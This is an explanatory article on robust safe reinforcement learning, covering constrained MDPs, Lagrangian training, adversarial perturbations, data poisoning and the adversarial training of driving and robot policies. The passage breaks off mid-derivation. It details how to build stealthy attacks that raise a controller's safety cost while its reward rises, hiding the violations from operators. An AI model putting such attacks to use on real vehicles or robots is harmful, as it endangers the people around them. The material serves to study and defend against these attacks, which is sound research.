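# Robust safe reinforcement learning under adversarial perturbations of training data

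## What safe reinforcement learning is, and what it means to perturb its training data

Safe reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to earn reward while keeping a separate measure of harm, the cost, under a set limit. Researchers study it for driving, robotics and medical treatment, where high reward does not justify serious harm. The agent usually learns in a simulator, and an agent that stays under the limit there can exceed it on a real road if a sensor is off by ten centimetres or the surface is wet. Robust methods try to prevent this by training the agent against an adversary, a second procedure that searches for the small changes to the agent's inputs or surroundings that raise cost most. The agent has to learn to stay under the limit despite those changes.

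### Reward, cost and the limit

In reinforcement learning, an agent interacts with an environment in a sequence of steps. At each step, the agent observes the environment's state and chooses an action, and the environment returns a reward and moves to a new state. The agent chooses actions using a policy, written π, which is now usually a neural network. The record of states, actions and rewards is called a trajectory. For example, if the agent drives a car, the state is the car's position in the lane, heading and speed, the actions are steering and throttle, and the reward is the distance covered in each tenth of a second.

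Training aims to maximize the discounted return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. Discounting keeps the total finite on an endless task and gives earlier rewards more weight. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a long overview of the field, gives an example with γ = 0.99, where a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. It also interprets γ = 1 − 1/T as an expected lifetime of about T steps, so at 0.99 the car plans over roughly 100 steps, or ten seconds. The value of a policy π, written V_r(π), is its expected return.

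Nothing so far stops the car from cutting across the lane marking on every bend. A designer could subtract a penalty from the reward, but would have to guess how large to make it. The constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) avoids the guess by keeping harm in a separate account. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, trace the framework to Eitan Altman's work of 1999 and call it the prevalent formalism in the field. It adds a cost signal, here 1 for every step with a wheel over the line and 0 otherwise, and a cost threshold κ. With V_c(π) for the expected discounted total of cost, the problem reads:

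> maximise V_r(π) over all policies π, subject to V_c(π) ≤ κ

A car that spent its whole trip over the line would incur a cost of 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100, so κ = 5 lets it spend about a twentieth of its discounted time there. The limit applies to the average across trips, so a policy that never crosses the line on nineteen trips and spends the twentieth entirely over it also averages 5 and meets the limit. Kushwaha and colleagues describe stricter constraints that must hold at every step, such as a minimum distance to other vehicles. These are harder to learn, and engineers often enforce them with a separate filter that overrides unsafe actions.

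### The primal-dual method and critics

The usual way to solve a CMDP is to put a price on cost and let training discover the right price. The price is a multiplier λ ≥ 0, and it joins the two accounts in one expression:

> L(π, λ) = V_r(π) − λ(V_c(π) − κ)

Training then alternates between two updates. With λ held fixed, the learner improves the policy on the penalised reward r − λc, which is ordinary reinforcement learning. Then it measures the policy's cost V_c(π) and resets λ to λ + η(V_c(π) − κ), or to zero if that number is negative, where η is a small step size. Suppose η is 0.01 and the car averages a cost of 20 against its limit of 5. Then λ rises by 0.15, and the penalty for each step over the line grows by the same amount. If the average cost later drops to 2, λ falls by 0.03.

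The multiplier is a running sum of past violations (*CSPO*, 2026), so it lags behind the policy's current behavior. It is still high when the car has already returned to its lane, which makes the policy overcautious. The multiplier then falls, and the car drifts out again. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, compared the update rule to the integral part of a feedback controller and added the two missing parts, which respond to the present violation and its rate of change. This reduced the oscillation, but Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, still list oscillation and frequent violations as faults of both the old rule and the improved one. A primal-dual learner can therefore break its limit during training even without an adversary.

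To improve the policy, the learner uses a critic, a network that takes a state and an action and predicts the discounted total of reward or cost if the agent takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards. Safe reinforcement learning commonly uses one critic for reward, Q_r, and one for cost, Q_c. After each step, the learner compares Q_c(s, a) with the cost that has just occurred plus γ times the critic's prediction for the next step, and adjusts the network to shrink the difference. When the car is twenty centimetres inside the line and sliding outwards at speed, its cost at that instant is zero, but a good cost critic returns a high number. The policy update favours actions for which Q_r − λQ_c is large, and an adversary can use the same cost critic to search for harmful perturbations.

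### Four points where a perturbation can enter

Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) stress in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* that a reinforcement learner gathers its examples as it trains, whereas an image classifier learns from a fixed set of pictures. The reinforcement learner's training data are therefore mostly trajectories that its policy has produced. On-policy methods learn only from trajectories that the current policy has just produced, while off-policy methods also draw on a replay buffer, which stores steps from earlier policies. In both cases, a change to one step affects the data collected afterwards. For example, if an adversary nudges a car towards the line at step 10, the car begins step 11 closer to the line, and all the data it records from then on come from a different stretch of road.

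Researchers in safe reinforcement learning have mostly perturbed the observation. The adversary ν replaces the true state s with a false reading ν(s), and the policy π acts on that reading, which is written π∘ν. The environment's next state still depends on s. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, illustrate this with a car that plans its route from a slightly wrong GPS position and hits a wall.

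An adversary can also perturb the action instead of the observation. In *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025), the policy chooses an action a, the adversary adds a small perturbation δ, and the environment executes a + δ. For example, a driver might ask for two degrees of steering and the wheels would turn three.

An adversary can also perturb the environment's transition, which is its rule for getting from one state to the next. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) had an adversary push on parts of a simulated robot's body, because they reasoned that an error in the simulator's physics acts like an extra force. For the car, this could be a gust of wind or a patch of ice. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024) point out in their survey, *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial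 Attacks and Training*, that a trainer can perturb an observation or an action in any simulator by editing a list of numbers, but needs access to the simulator itself to change a transition. A shove to the car alters the rest of the trajectory whatever the policy does, whereas a false reading matters only if it changes what the policy does.

Last, someone can alter a stored record after the event. The car's actual driving doesn't change, but the entry in the buffer now gives a different position, reward or cost. Schott and colleagues count five perturbable elements because they treat the state before a transition, the transition rule and the state after it as separate elements. They exclude changes to the reward because the agent uses reward only in training. When the concern is perturbed training data, that is a reason to include reward and cost records.

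An adversary without limits could show the car an empty straight road forever, and no policy would help. Each state s therefore has a perturbation set B(s), the readings that the adversary may substitute for s. This set is usually a ball of radius ε, containing all readings s′ with ‖s′ − s‖ ≤ ε. Under the ℓ∞ norm, which measures the largest single difference, every sensor channel may be off by ε at once. Under the ℓ₂ norm, the ordinary straight-line distance, ε limits the combined error across channels. Choosing ε requires judging how large perturbations can realistically be. Schott and colleagues warn that if the set is too large, the policy must do equally well in wildly unrealistic conditions and eventually degenerates into choosing every action with equal probability.

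A ball around each state also treats every step separately, but real sensor faults often build up. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026) object to this standard set for that reason in *TCRL*, and instead limit how much the perturbation can change from one step to the next. The limit grows with the size of past perturbations. The resulting errors resemble a position estimate that drifts, while the standard set also permits an error that flips from left to right ten times a second.

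### The two-level problem

Put the cost threshold and the adversary together, and training has to solve one optimisation problem inside another:

> choose π to maximise V_r(π∘ν\*(π)), subject to V_c(π∘ν\*(π)) ≤ κ,
>
> where ν\*(π) maximises V_c(π∘ν) over all ν with ν(s) in B(s) for every state s

This nested problem is called bi-level optimisation. The inner problem is to find the perturbations that most increase a given policy's expected total cost; its solution is the maximum-cost adversary. The outer problem is to find the policy with the highest reward that stays under the cost limit against that adversary. The adversary is written ν\*(π) because it depends on the policy. For example, once the car has learned to discount readings that place it too far left, the worst perturbation may be one that misreports its speed. A policy trained against a single fixed adversary can overfit to it,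 which is why Pinto and colleagues kept retraining theirs.

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, write the constraint slightly differently, requiring it to hold for every permitted ν. The two forms agree on cost, because no permitted adversary produces a higher cost than ν\*(π), but they differ on reward. The two-level problem measures reward only under the cost-maximising adversary, and some other adversary might leave the car safely in its lane but make it drive very slowly.

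*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) restates the usual setup for robust reinforcement learning without a cost limit, a zero-sum game in which the adversary's reward is the negative of the learner's. Safe reinforcement learning doesn't fit this setup because an attack that raises cost can also raise the learner's reward. For example, one perturbation of the car's readings might make it drive timidly, with a return of 240 and a cost of 3, while another makes it clip every bend, with a return of 260 and a cost of 12. An adversary that minimises reward would choose the first, which keeps the car within the cost limit of 5. An adversary that maximises cost would choose the second, even though it gives the learner more reward. Liu and colleagues saw something like this in simulation, where an attack designed to lower reward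 often failed to raise cost, probably because it kept the agent away from risky regions.

The learner and the adversary become more opposed as the multiplier λ grows. For a given λ, the learner maximises V_r − λ(V_c − κ) and the adversary maximises V_c. When λ is zero, cost drops out of the learner's objective, and the same outcome may even be best for both. When λ is large, cost dominates the learner's objective and the game is close to zero-sum. Pinto and colleagues could rely on the equilibrium value of a zero-sum game being the same whichever side optimises first. This is not guaranteed in games that are not zero-sum, so the order matters. In the two-level problem, the policy commits first and the adversary responds. *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2022) uses the same leader-and-follower order for robust training in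 general.

*Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that the adversary's best move in a zero-sum game is nearly always the largest possible disturbance, which teaches a driving policy little if the policy cannot recover. The paper therefore adds a cooperative term to the adversary's reward, so that the disturbances grow as the driver improves.

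### Deliberate perturbation and data poisoning

The trainer introduces the perturbations described so far to prepare the policy for errors or attacks it may encounter after deployment. The trainer sets ε, knows the true state behind every false reading, computes cost from what the car actually did, and can switch the adversary off.

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data by inserting or modifying samples. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026) limits the attacker to influencing the data stream, with no control over the learning algorithm. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) lists earlier attacks on reward and cost signals, on actions before the environment executes them, on transitions, and on stored batches.

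The two cases differ in what the trainer knows. Suppose an outsider changes the cost from 1 to 0 wherever the car crosses the line on one particular bend in the stored trips. The cost critic then learns that crossing there is harmless. Training the car to withstand ten-centimetre sensor errors would not help, because the search for harmful errors relies on the same falsified costs. A method can be robust to perturbed observations or to poisoned records without being robust to both.

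### Origins

The field grew out of work on adversarial examples, which are inputs changed so slightly that a person may not notice, but enough to make a neural network misclassify them. In 2017, Huang and colleagues applied the idea to reinforcement learning policies. They used a fast method that computes the gradient of the network's loss once and shifts each pixel by at most ε in the direction that increases the loss. Across four Atari games and three training algorithms, a shift of 0.001 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1 often cut the score by half or more. They also suggested that paint on a road might one day confuse a lane-following car.

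In the same year, Pinto and colleagues made the attacker part of training. Their method drew on a branch of control engineering that designs for worst-case disturbances. They trained a policy for some rounds against a fixed adversary, then trained the adversary against the fixed policy, and repeated the cycle.

In 2020, Zhang, Chen and colleagues defined the state-adversarial Markov decision process to model perturbed observations, and introduced the notation ν(s) and B(s). They proved that the strongest adversary against a fixed policy has a well-defined value that repeated updates converge to. When the policy is also optimised against the adversary, however, in some cases no single policy that acts on the current observation alone is best in every state. They also reported that mixing adversarial states into the replay buffer tended to destabilise training or add little robustness. A sequel,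 *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021), returned to alternating training, with an adversary that learns to falsify observations.

All of this work measured damage as lost reward. In 2022, Liu and colleagues also considered the cost threshold and found that policies that almost never violated it in clean simulation became unsafe under small perturbations of their observations. *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (2026) studies an adversary that acts on the environment instead of the sensors. This adversary shares control over how the state evolves and can choose disturbances specifically to violate the constraint.

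## How the most harmful perturbations are found

### Why a good safe policy is fragile

Training pushes a policy to earn as much reward as its cost threshold κ allows, and keeping a safety margin usually reduces reward. Liu and colleagues formalized this with two proofs about tempting policies. A policy is safe if its expected total cost is at most κ, and tempting if it earns more reward than any safe policy.

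Every tempting policy exceeds the threshold κ, because it earns more reward than the best policy that stays within κ. A designer can eliminate tempting policies by raising κ until even the highest-earning policy falls within it, but the threshold then no longer constrains anything and ordinary reinforcement learning would be enough.

The second proof shows that when tempting policies exist, the best safe policy has an expected cost equal to the threshold κ. Suppose κ = 5, a safe policy has reward 10 and cost 2, and a tempting policy has reward 20 and cost 12. Before each trip, the agent picks the tempting policy with probability 0.3 or the safe one with probability 0.7, and follows it until the trip ends. The expected cost is 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 12 = 5, which equals κ, and the expected reward is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 20 = 13. This mixture is safe and has a higher reward than the original safe policy,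 which was therefore not the best. The weight 0.3 is (5 − 2)/(12 − 2), the threshold minus the safe policy's cost, divided by the difference between the two policies' costs. The same construction improves on any policy whose cost is below κ.

The proof assumes that policies can be mixed, meaning that the agent can choose between policies by a coin toss and follow the chosen one for a whole trip. Liu and colleagues enlarge the set of policies to allow this. They add that most environments do not need the larger set, because the achievable costs form a continuous range, so some ordinary policy will cost exactly κ. This is weaker than the lemma, because a policy that costs exactly κ may not earn the most reward.

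A policy whose expected cost is already at the limit breaks it as soon as a perturbation raises that cost. The best safe policy also breaks the limit if a perturbation raises its reward, because the perturbed policy π∘ν then earns more than any safe policy can, which makes it a tempting policy. This isn't guaranteed for other safe policies. If the best safe policy earns 13, a perturbation could raise a weaker policy's reward from 9 to 11 without making it unsafe.

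Most of the policies that Liu and colleagues attacked were not at the edge of the cost limit. The limit was 5, and in four of six tasks the average cost without perturbation was below 1.5, so the lemma cannot fully explain what happened to them. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* illustrates a second weakness with an agent that crosses a small grid to a target while avoiding traps. The agent's policy is a lookup table, so the weakness does not come from a neural network. An adversary that can only report a neighbouring cell instead of the true one still makes the agent walk into a trap repeatedly, because an action that is right in one cell can be disastrous in the next.

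### Five adversaries

Liu and colleagues judge an adversary by its effectiveness and stealth. Effectiveness is the increase in cost, V_c(π∘ν) − V_c(π). An adversary is stealthy if reward does not fall, because an operator can easily watch speed and progress but may not notice a safety violation until the car hits something. The maximum-cost adversary maximises V_c(π∘ν), and the maximum-reward adversary maximises V_r(π∘ν). In practice, a program has to pick one false observation s̃ at each step, using the rules in the table.

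| Adversary | False observation s̃, chosen from B(s) | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Random | a uniform draw from B(s) | the size of B(s) |
| Maximum action difference (MAD) | argmax of D(π(s̃), π(s)) | the policy and its gradients |
| Adaptive MAD | the MAD choice if V_c(s) ≥ ξ, otherwise s itself | the same, plus an estimate of future cost V_c |
| Maximum-cost | argmax of the expected Q_c(s, a), with a drawn from π(s̃) | the policy, its gradients and a cost critic |
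| Maximum-reward | argmax of the expected Q_r(s, a), with a drawn from π(s̃) | the policy, its gradients and a reward critic |

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. For a policy that outputs an average action plus noise of fixed size, it reduces to the squared distance between the two average actions, with each component scaled by the noise. Zhang and colleagues designed MAD in 2020 to work without a critic. It searches for the reading that changes the action most, on the reasoning that a policy whose actions barely change cannot lose much reward. However, MAD doesn't push the action in any particular direction, so it may make the car brake hard as readily as swerve over the line.

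Liu and colleagues designed Adaptive MAD to test that method fairly in safe reinforcement learning. A wrong action in the middle of an empty lane does little harm, so Adaptive MAD perturbs the observation only when the predicted future cost is high. Their implementation sorts a batch of states by predicted cost and perturbs roughly the top tenth.

The maximum-reward adversary pursues the same goal as the learner, but it can still make the policy unsafe. By the first lemma, in a task with tempting policies, the learner can collect more reward than it already does only by exceeding the safety threshold. The adversary uses false readings to lead the policy past that threshold.

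### Searching with gradients

For every adversary except the random one, the program solves a small optimisation problem each time it perturbs an observation. Like training, this search uses gradients, but it adjusts the network's input while holding the weights fixed. The procedure for the maximum-cost adversary is as follows.

1. Read the true state s and set the candidate observation s̃ equal to s.
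2. Feed s̃ to the policy and take the action π(s̃).
3. Feed the true state and that action to the cost critic, which returns Q_c(s, π(s̃)).
4. Work backwards through the critic and the policy to find how the score changes with each component of s̃.
5. Move s̃ a small distance in the direction that raises the score.
6. If s̃ has left the perturbation set, project it back to the nearest permitted point. Under the ℓ∞ norm this means clipping each component to within ε of its true value.
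7. Repeat from step 2, and finally show s̃ to the policy.

Steps 4 to 6 amount to one update:

> s̃ ← Proj[ s̃ + η ∇Q_c(s, π(s̃)) ]

Here ∇ is the gradient with respect to s̃, η is the step size, and Proj is the projection into B(s). Liu and colleagues print a minus sign before η, which suits an attack that lowers a score, but an attack that raises a score needs a plus sign.

Suppose the car is 30 cm from the line and the adversary can change the reading by up to 10 cm. The policy is trained to hold 30 cm, and steers 0.05 degrees towards the line for each centimetre by which the reading exceeds that distance. From the true position, the critic predicts a future cost of 3 if the car drives straight, plus 4 for each degree of steering towards the line. The predicted cost therefore rises by 0.05 × 4 = 0.2 for each centimetre added to the reading. If the step size turns that slope into a move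 of 6 cm, the first update gives a reading of 36 cm, a steering angle of 0.3 degrees and a predicted cost of 4.2. The second update gives 42 cm, which the projection reduces to 40 cm, so the policy steers 0.5 degrees towards the line and the predicted cost rises to 5.

The critic's first input must remain the true state throughout, because the car will move from its actual position, not its observed one. An earlier attack used the false observation for both inputs, and Zhang and colleagues found the corrected form more successful. Liu and colleagues give the further reason that a critic may be unreliable on states it has never encountered.

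For the same reason, the search needs a critic that scores actions. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an on-policy algorithm, learns only V(s), an estimate of the future return from a state. Maximising V(s) over false observations would find the observation that would be most dangerous if it were true, rather than the one that provokes the most dangerous action. Liu and colleagues therefore trained two extra critics, Q_r and Q_c, alongside PPO solely for the adversaries to use.

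For MAD, a gradient search that starts at the true observation never moves. The action difference is zero when s̃ = s and positive elsewhere, so its gradient is zero at s. Zhang and colleagues solve this by adding a little random noise at each update, which moves the candidate away from s.

Liu and colleagues limited the maximum-cost and maximum-reward searches to 200 updates each and the MAD search to 60, stopping early once neither the score nor the observation was changing much. They found that the critic-based search took under 10 milliseconds.

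### Training the adversary as an agent

The alternative is to treat the choice of false observations as a reinforcement learning problem in its own right. If the policy π stays fixed, an adversary can regard the policy and the road together as its environment. Its state is the true state s, its action is the false observation s̃, and its reward at each step is whatever cost the policy has just incurred. The next state arrives with probability

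> p̂(s′ | s, s̃) = Σₐ π(a | s̃) p(s′ | s, a)

The policy picks an action a after seeing s̃, and the environment responds to a from the true state s. A large penalty keeps the adversary from choosing s̃ outside B(s). The best policy in this new decision process is the maximum-cost adversary. Because the process is an ordinary Markov decision process, by standard theory a best adversary exists and need not randomise. Liu and colleagues prove both facts this way, but use the gradient search in their experiments.

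*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* applied the construction in 2021, using lost reward in place of cost. The adversary is a neural network that outputs a perturbation Δ. The program clips s + Δ to the permitted set and passes the result to the policy. The adversary receives the negative of the policy's reward, and PPO trains the adversary over many episodes. This training requires running the policy and observing the results, but not access to the policy's gradients.

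The learned adversary also found much worse perturbations. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, a policy trained with plain PPO earned a reward of 5,687 without perturbation. Random noise lowered this to 5,261, an attack guided by a critic to 4,934, and MAD to 1,759. The learned adversary lowered it to −872, and the robot walked in the wrong direction. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, the learned adversary lowered the reward from 7,117 to −660. These figures slightly overstate its strength because they are the best results over several training settings, but such tuning would not explain the gap of 5,800 between it and the critic attack on Ant.

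A learned adversary requires a full training run for each policy attacked, and it goes out of date when the policy changes. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021) aims to make this search more efficient. Its method, PA-AD, defines the adversary's decision process in terms of changes to the policy's behaviour instead of changes to the observation. PA-AD outperformed earlier attacks across Atari games and simulated robots, and it also measures damage as lost reward.

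### What the attacks do to ordinary safe policies

Liu and colleagues tested their five adversaries on policies trained with PPO-Lagrangian, a primal-dual method built on PPO, without robust training. In the Run tasks, a robot earns reward for covering ground and incurs cost when it leaves a corridor or exceeds a speed limit, so it can earn more reward by speeding. In the Circle tasks, it earns reward for going round a large circle but incurs cost outside a strip narrower than the circle, so it can earn more reward by following the full circle. The table gives the average cost per episode, over 50 episodes for each of five training seeds. The perturbation size ε is 0.05 for the car and 0.025 for the drone and the ant, and the cost limit during training was 5 throughout.

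| Task | No attack | Random | MAD | Adaptive MAD | Maximum-cost | Maximum-reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 0.16 | 16.66 | 0.04 | 3.70 | 184.04 | 184.08 |
| Drone-Run | 0.00 | 20.53 | 48.30 | 1.76 | 79.00 | 78.82 |
| Ant-Run | 1.30 | 2.24 | 7.13 | 2.53 | 65.56 | 120.68 |
| Car-Circle | 1.32 | 29.56 | 4.91 | 21.85 | 38.56 | 89.23 |
| Drone-Circle | 4.55 | 14.26 | 42.04 | 29.04 | 24.14 | 20.01 |
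| Ant-Circle | 4.47 | 4.86 | 4.90 | 5.26 | 67.43 | 80.59 |

In Car-Run, the maximum-cost adversary raises cost from 0.16 to 184.04. An episode lasts 200 steps, so the car goes from almost never breaking a rule to incurring nearly one unit of cost per step. Its reward rises from 561 to 625, so anyone monitoring only reward would see an improvement.

Random noise is enough to break the limit in four of the six tasks. This matters because ordinary sensor error isn't optimised to cause harm either. The ant is much less sensitive to noise than the car or the drone, yet the two critic-based adversaries raise its cost to between 65 and 121.

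Liu and colleagues found that policies from three other safe learning algorithms share PPO-Lagrangian's weakness. On the two car tasks, these policies had near-zero cost without perturbation and high cost under attack. One of the algorithms, SAC-Lagrangian, rewards the policy for keeping its actions somewhat random. Increasing that randomness did not help, though it might be expected to make the policy less brittle. In Car-Run, the policy rewarded most for randomness had the highest cost under attack, at 168.

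Attacks that lower reward are poor at making an agent unsafe in these tasks. Liu and colleagues ran a minimum-reward adversary on four of them. In Car-Run it cut reward from 561 to 497 and left cost at zero. In Ant-Run it cut reward from 703 to 498, and cost also fell, from 1.3 to 0.03. A Run robot earns reward by moving forward quickly, so the simplest way to reduce its reward is to slow it down, which keeps it under the speed limit. The same will hold wherever risk and reward rise together, as they normally do in tasks that need a cost threshold. But if crashing a car were the best way to reduce its reward, the minimum-reward adversary would be dangerous.

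MAD is erratic because, as noted above, it has no preferred direction. Its effect ranges from none in Car-Run to large in Drone-Run. The adaptive version is stronger in only three of the six tasks by Liu and colleagues' own figures, although they describe it as the stronger of the two. In Drone-Run, adaptive MAD causes a cost of 1.76, compared with 48.30 for plain MAD. One likely reason is that adaptive MAD mostly perturbs states that are already close to danger. A drone that starts each episode well inside the limits may need many small errors to get near them, and adaptive MAD leaves most of the states where those errors would begin unperturbed.

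### Why the search misses the worst case

Liu and colleagues find the strength of the maximum-reward adversary surprising. Their results also imply, although the paper doesn't say so, that the practical maximum-cost search finds perturbations well short of the worst. In Ant-Run, the maximum-reward adversary causes a cost of 120.68, while the maximum-cost adversary causes 65.56. Both choose from the same perturbation set, so a true cost maximiser would cause at least as much cost as the maximum-reward adversary.

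The maximum-reward adversary's lead in cost over the maximum-cost adversary in Ant-Run is too large for discounting to reverse. The adversary's objective discounts later costs, with γ = 0.995, while the table adds costs up without discounting, so the two measures could in principle rank the adversaries differently. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the cost in the Run tasks as at most 1 per step. If the maximum-cost adversary's 65.56 fell as early as possible in a 200-step episode, where discounting reduces it least, and the maximum-reward adversary's 120.68 fell as late as possible, the discounted totals would be about 56 and 61.

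The maximum-reward search also fails to maximize reward. The adversary can always leave the observations unchanged, so it should never reduce reward, but it reduces it from 447 to 296 in Car-Circle and from 707 to 122 in Drone-Circle.

Drone-Circle is also the only task where MAD, which ignores cost, causes more cost than the maximum-cost adversary (42.04 against 24.14). The results there vary a lot between episodes, and early crashes may explain the gap. When Fan and colleagues attacked a drone in the same task with increasing strength, the cost per step kept rising while the share of episodes that ended early went from 4% to 94%. A crashed drone stops accumulating cost, so if the maximum-cost search crashes the drone early, its low total understates the harm. Even then, the search has failed to maximise total cost, since a true maximiser would keep the drone in the air and out of bounds.

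Three defects could produce these results, and they probably act together.

The first is critic error. The search maximises the critic's prediction, so it is only as good as the critic. Zhang and colleagues warned of this in 2020 and trained a separate critic for the attack, with a penalty that stops its score from jumping when the action changes slightly. On Walker2d, another simulated robot, an attack using the critic from training lowered the reward only from 4,620 to 4,589, while the attack using the separate critic lowered it to 914. Liu and colleagues also suspect critic error. When they blended the two objectives in Car-Circle, every blend they reported caused a cost between 75 and 85, against 39 for the maximum-cost objective alone. They found no blend that was consistently best, and suggested giving more weight to whichever critic has learned better.

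The results for the other algorithms fit this account. Against policies trained with SAC-Lagrangian and CVPO, which are off-policy methods, the maximum-cost adversary caused more cost than the maximum-reward adversary in every comparison, such as 98 to 52 for CVPO in Car-Circle. Against FOCOPS, an on-policy method like PPO-Lagrangian, the maximum-reward adversary caused more cost in Car-Circle, and the two were nearly level in Car-Run. An off-policy learner such as SAC needs action critics for its own training, whereas the on-policy experiments had to add them for the adversary. Better cost critics in the off-policy experiments would explain the pattern, but the policies also differ, and nobody has separated the two effects. The PPO-Lagrangian results are not enough to conclude that luring a policy with reward is generally more harmful than attacking its safety directly.

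A second defect is that gradients give only local information. The search starts at the true observation and follows the gradient, so it can stop at a local maximum while a higher one lies elsewhere in the perturbation set. The gradient can also be close to zero. Cost in these tasks is either 0 or 1, and far from the boundary a cost critic may predict almost the same low value for every action. Fan and colleagues encountered this problem on a real wheeled robot driving round an indoor track. The cost critic's output was nearly flat within the permitted perturbations, and following its gradient mostly made the robot ease off the throttle. That attack drove the robot off the track in 3 of 10 runs, while a version of MAD with access to the policy's gradients did so in 5 of 5. The comparison is rough because the runs were few and came from different sessions, and this robot had only a critic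 that scores states.

The third defect would remain even with a perfect critic and an exhaustive search. The critic's prediction Q_c(s, a) assumes that the agent follows its policy *undisturbed* after action a. The adversary, however, will be back at the next step. Suppose it can choose between two false readings. One makes the car clip the line at once and recover, for a predicted cost of 1. The other moves the car 5 cm towards the line, from where an undisturbed policy would steer back, for a predicted cost of 0. The search picks the first. Yet if the adversary repeated the second reading at every step, the car might drift across the line and stay there for twenty steps. The true maximum-cost adversary satisfies a different equation, in which the future is also under attack:

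> V(s) = max over s̃ in B(s) of E[ c + γ V(s′) ], with the action drawn from π(s̃)

Here V(s) is the highest total cost that any permitted adversary can cause from s, and it appears on both sides of the equation. The gradient search replaces the V on the right with the future cost if there are no further perturbations. Liu and colleagues prove that repeated updates of the correct equation converge, but in their proof they then treat the one-step search as if it solved that equation. An adversary trained as an agent does account for future perturbations correctly, and Xu and colleagues build the same calculation into the critic.

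More recent evidence confirms that the search does not always find the most harmful perturbations. Fan and colleagues attacked policies that Liu and colleagues had released for four of these tasks, along with one driving policy, at three perturbation sizes each. Their attack uses recordings of safe behaviour and has no access to the target policy's network or critics. In 7 of the 15 settings it caused more cost than both the maximum-cost and the maximum-reward adversaries, which have full access. This attack does not always find the most harmful perturbations either, since in 3 of the 15 settings it caused no more cost than random noise.

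The cost found by any such search is therefore a lower bound on the worst case. If the search finds a perturbation that makes the policy violate its safety constraint, the policy is unsafe, but if it finds none, a better search might. Methods that compute bounds on the network's output can instead overestimate what an adversary can do. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes methods that take a policy and a perturbation set and calculate lower and upper limits on each component of the output that hold for every permitted perturbation. These limits may be wider than the range an adversary could actually reach. They also apply to the output at a single step, so bounding the total cost of a trip takes further work.

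## Training a policy on perturbed trajectories

ADV-PPOL, a training method from Liu and colleagues, runs the gradient-search attack while the policy gathers its training data, so the policy acts on false readings and learns from the cost that follows. It has two versions, one for the maximum-cost adversary and one for the maximum-reward adversary, both built on PPO-Lagrangian. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning for robots and vehicles, Lagrangian methods kept to the cost limit more consistently than a well-known alternative on the Safety Gym benchmark, though neither guarantees that any single trajectory is safe.

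### The training loop

Each round of training, or epoch, has five steps.

1. The policy drives a batch of trips. At each step the adversary searches for a harmful reading s̃ near the true state s, the policy acts on s̃, and the simulator moves the car from s. In Car-Run a batch holds 40,000 steps, or 200 trips of 200 steps.
2. The learner updates the policy and the multiplier λ. PPO makes an action more probable if it turned out better than expected and less probable if it turned out worse, and it limits how far each update can shift these probabilities. The calculation pairs each action with the false reading s̃, because that is what the policy saw. The learner repeats the update 80 times on the same batch in most tasks. It sets λ by comparing the cost of the perturbed trips with κ.
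3. The learner refits its estimates of future reward and cost on the true states, including the critics Q_r and Q_c that the adversary uses.
4. The trainer enlarges ε by a fixed amount, until it reaches its final value.
5. The adversary switches to the new policy, critics and ε. It has no network of its own, so it simply runs the same search on the updated networks.

Suppose a car can safely drive no closer than 30 cm to the line, and its policy steers to hold a reading of 30 cm. The adversary adds 10 cm to every reading, so the car settles at 20 cm and sometimes clips the line. The batch then contains many steps where the reading was 30 cm, the car drove straight and it incurred a cost soon afterwards. PPO makes driving straight less likely at that reading. Over many epochs, the policy learns to hold a reading of 40 cm, which keeps the attacked car at 30 cm. Without the adversary, the same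 policy keeps the car 40 cm from the line and earns less reward than it safely could.

### Why ε starts small

Liu and colleagues warn that a strong adversary can keep the agent from exploring and make it too conservative if the policy has not yet learned to earn reward. For example, if the car incurs a cost almost wherever it drives, λ climbs and the policy learns to stand still. The car then gathers no data on how to drive well, so the policy may never recover. If ε starts small and gradually increases, the policy first learns the task and then learns to keep a wider and wider margin. If the increase took 50 epochs, the car's ε would grow by 0.001 per epoch to its final value of 0.05.

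The schedule probably helps the adversary too. The critics are untrained at first, so using them to search for perturbations produces arbitrary ones, which a large ε would only make more disruptive. Liu and colleagues report no run with a constant ε, so the size of the benefit is unknown. They test each policy at the final ε used in training, so the results do not cover larger perturbations.

### What the Bellman contraction result covers

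The learner in step 2 needs accurate estimates of how much reward and cost the policy collects under attack. Liu and colleagues prove that such estimates are possible for one policy π and one fixed, deterministic adversary ν. Let f stand for either reward or cost, and let V be any guess at the expected discounted total of f from each state. The Bellman operator T turns this guess into a new one:

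> (TV)(s) = Σₐ π(a | ν(s)) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [ f(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′) ]

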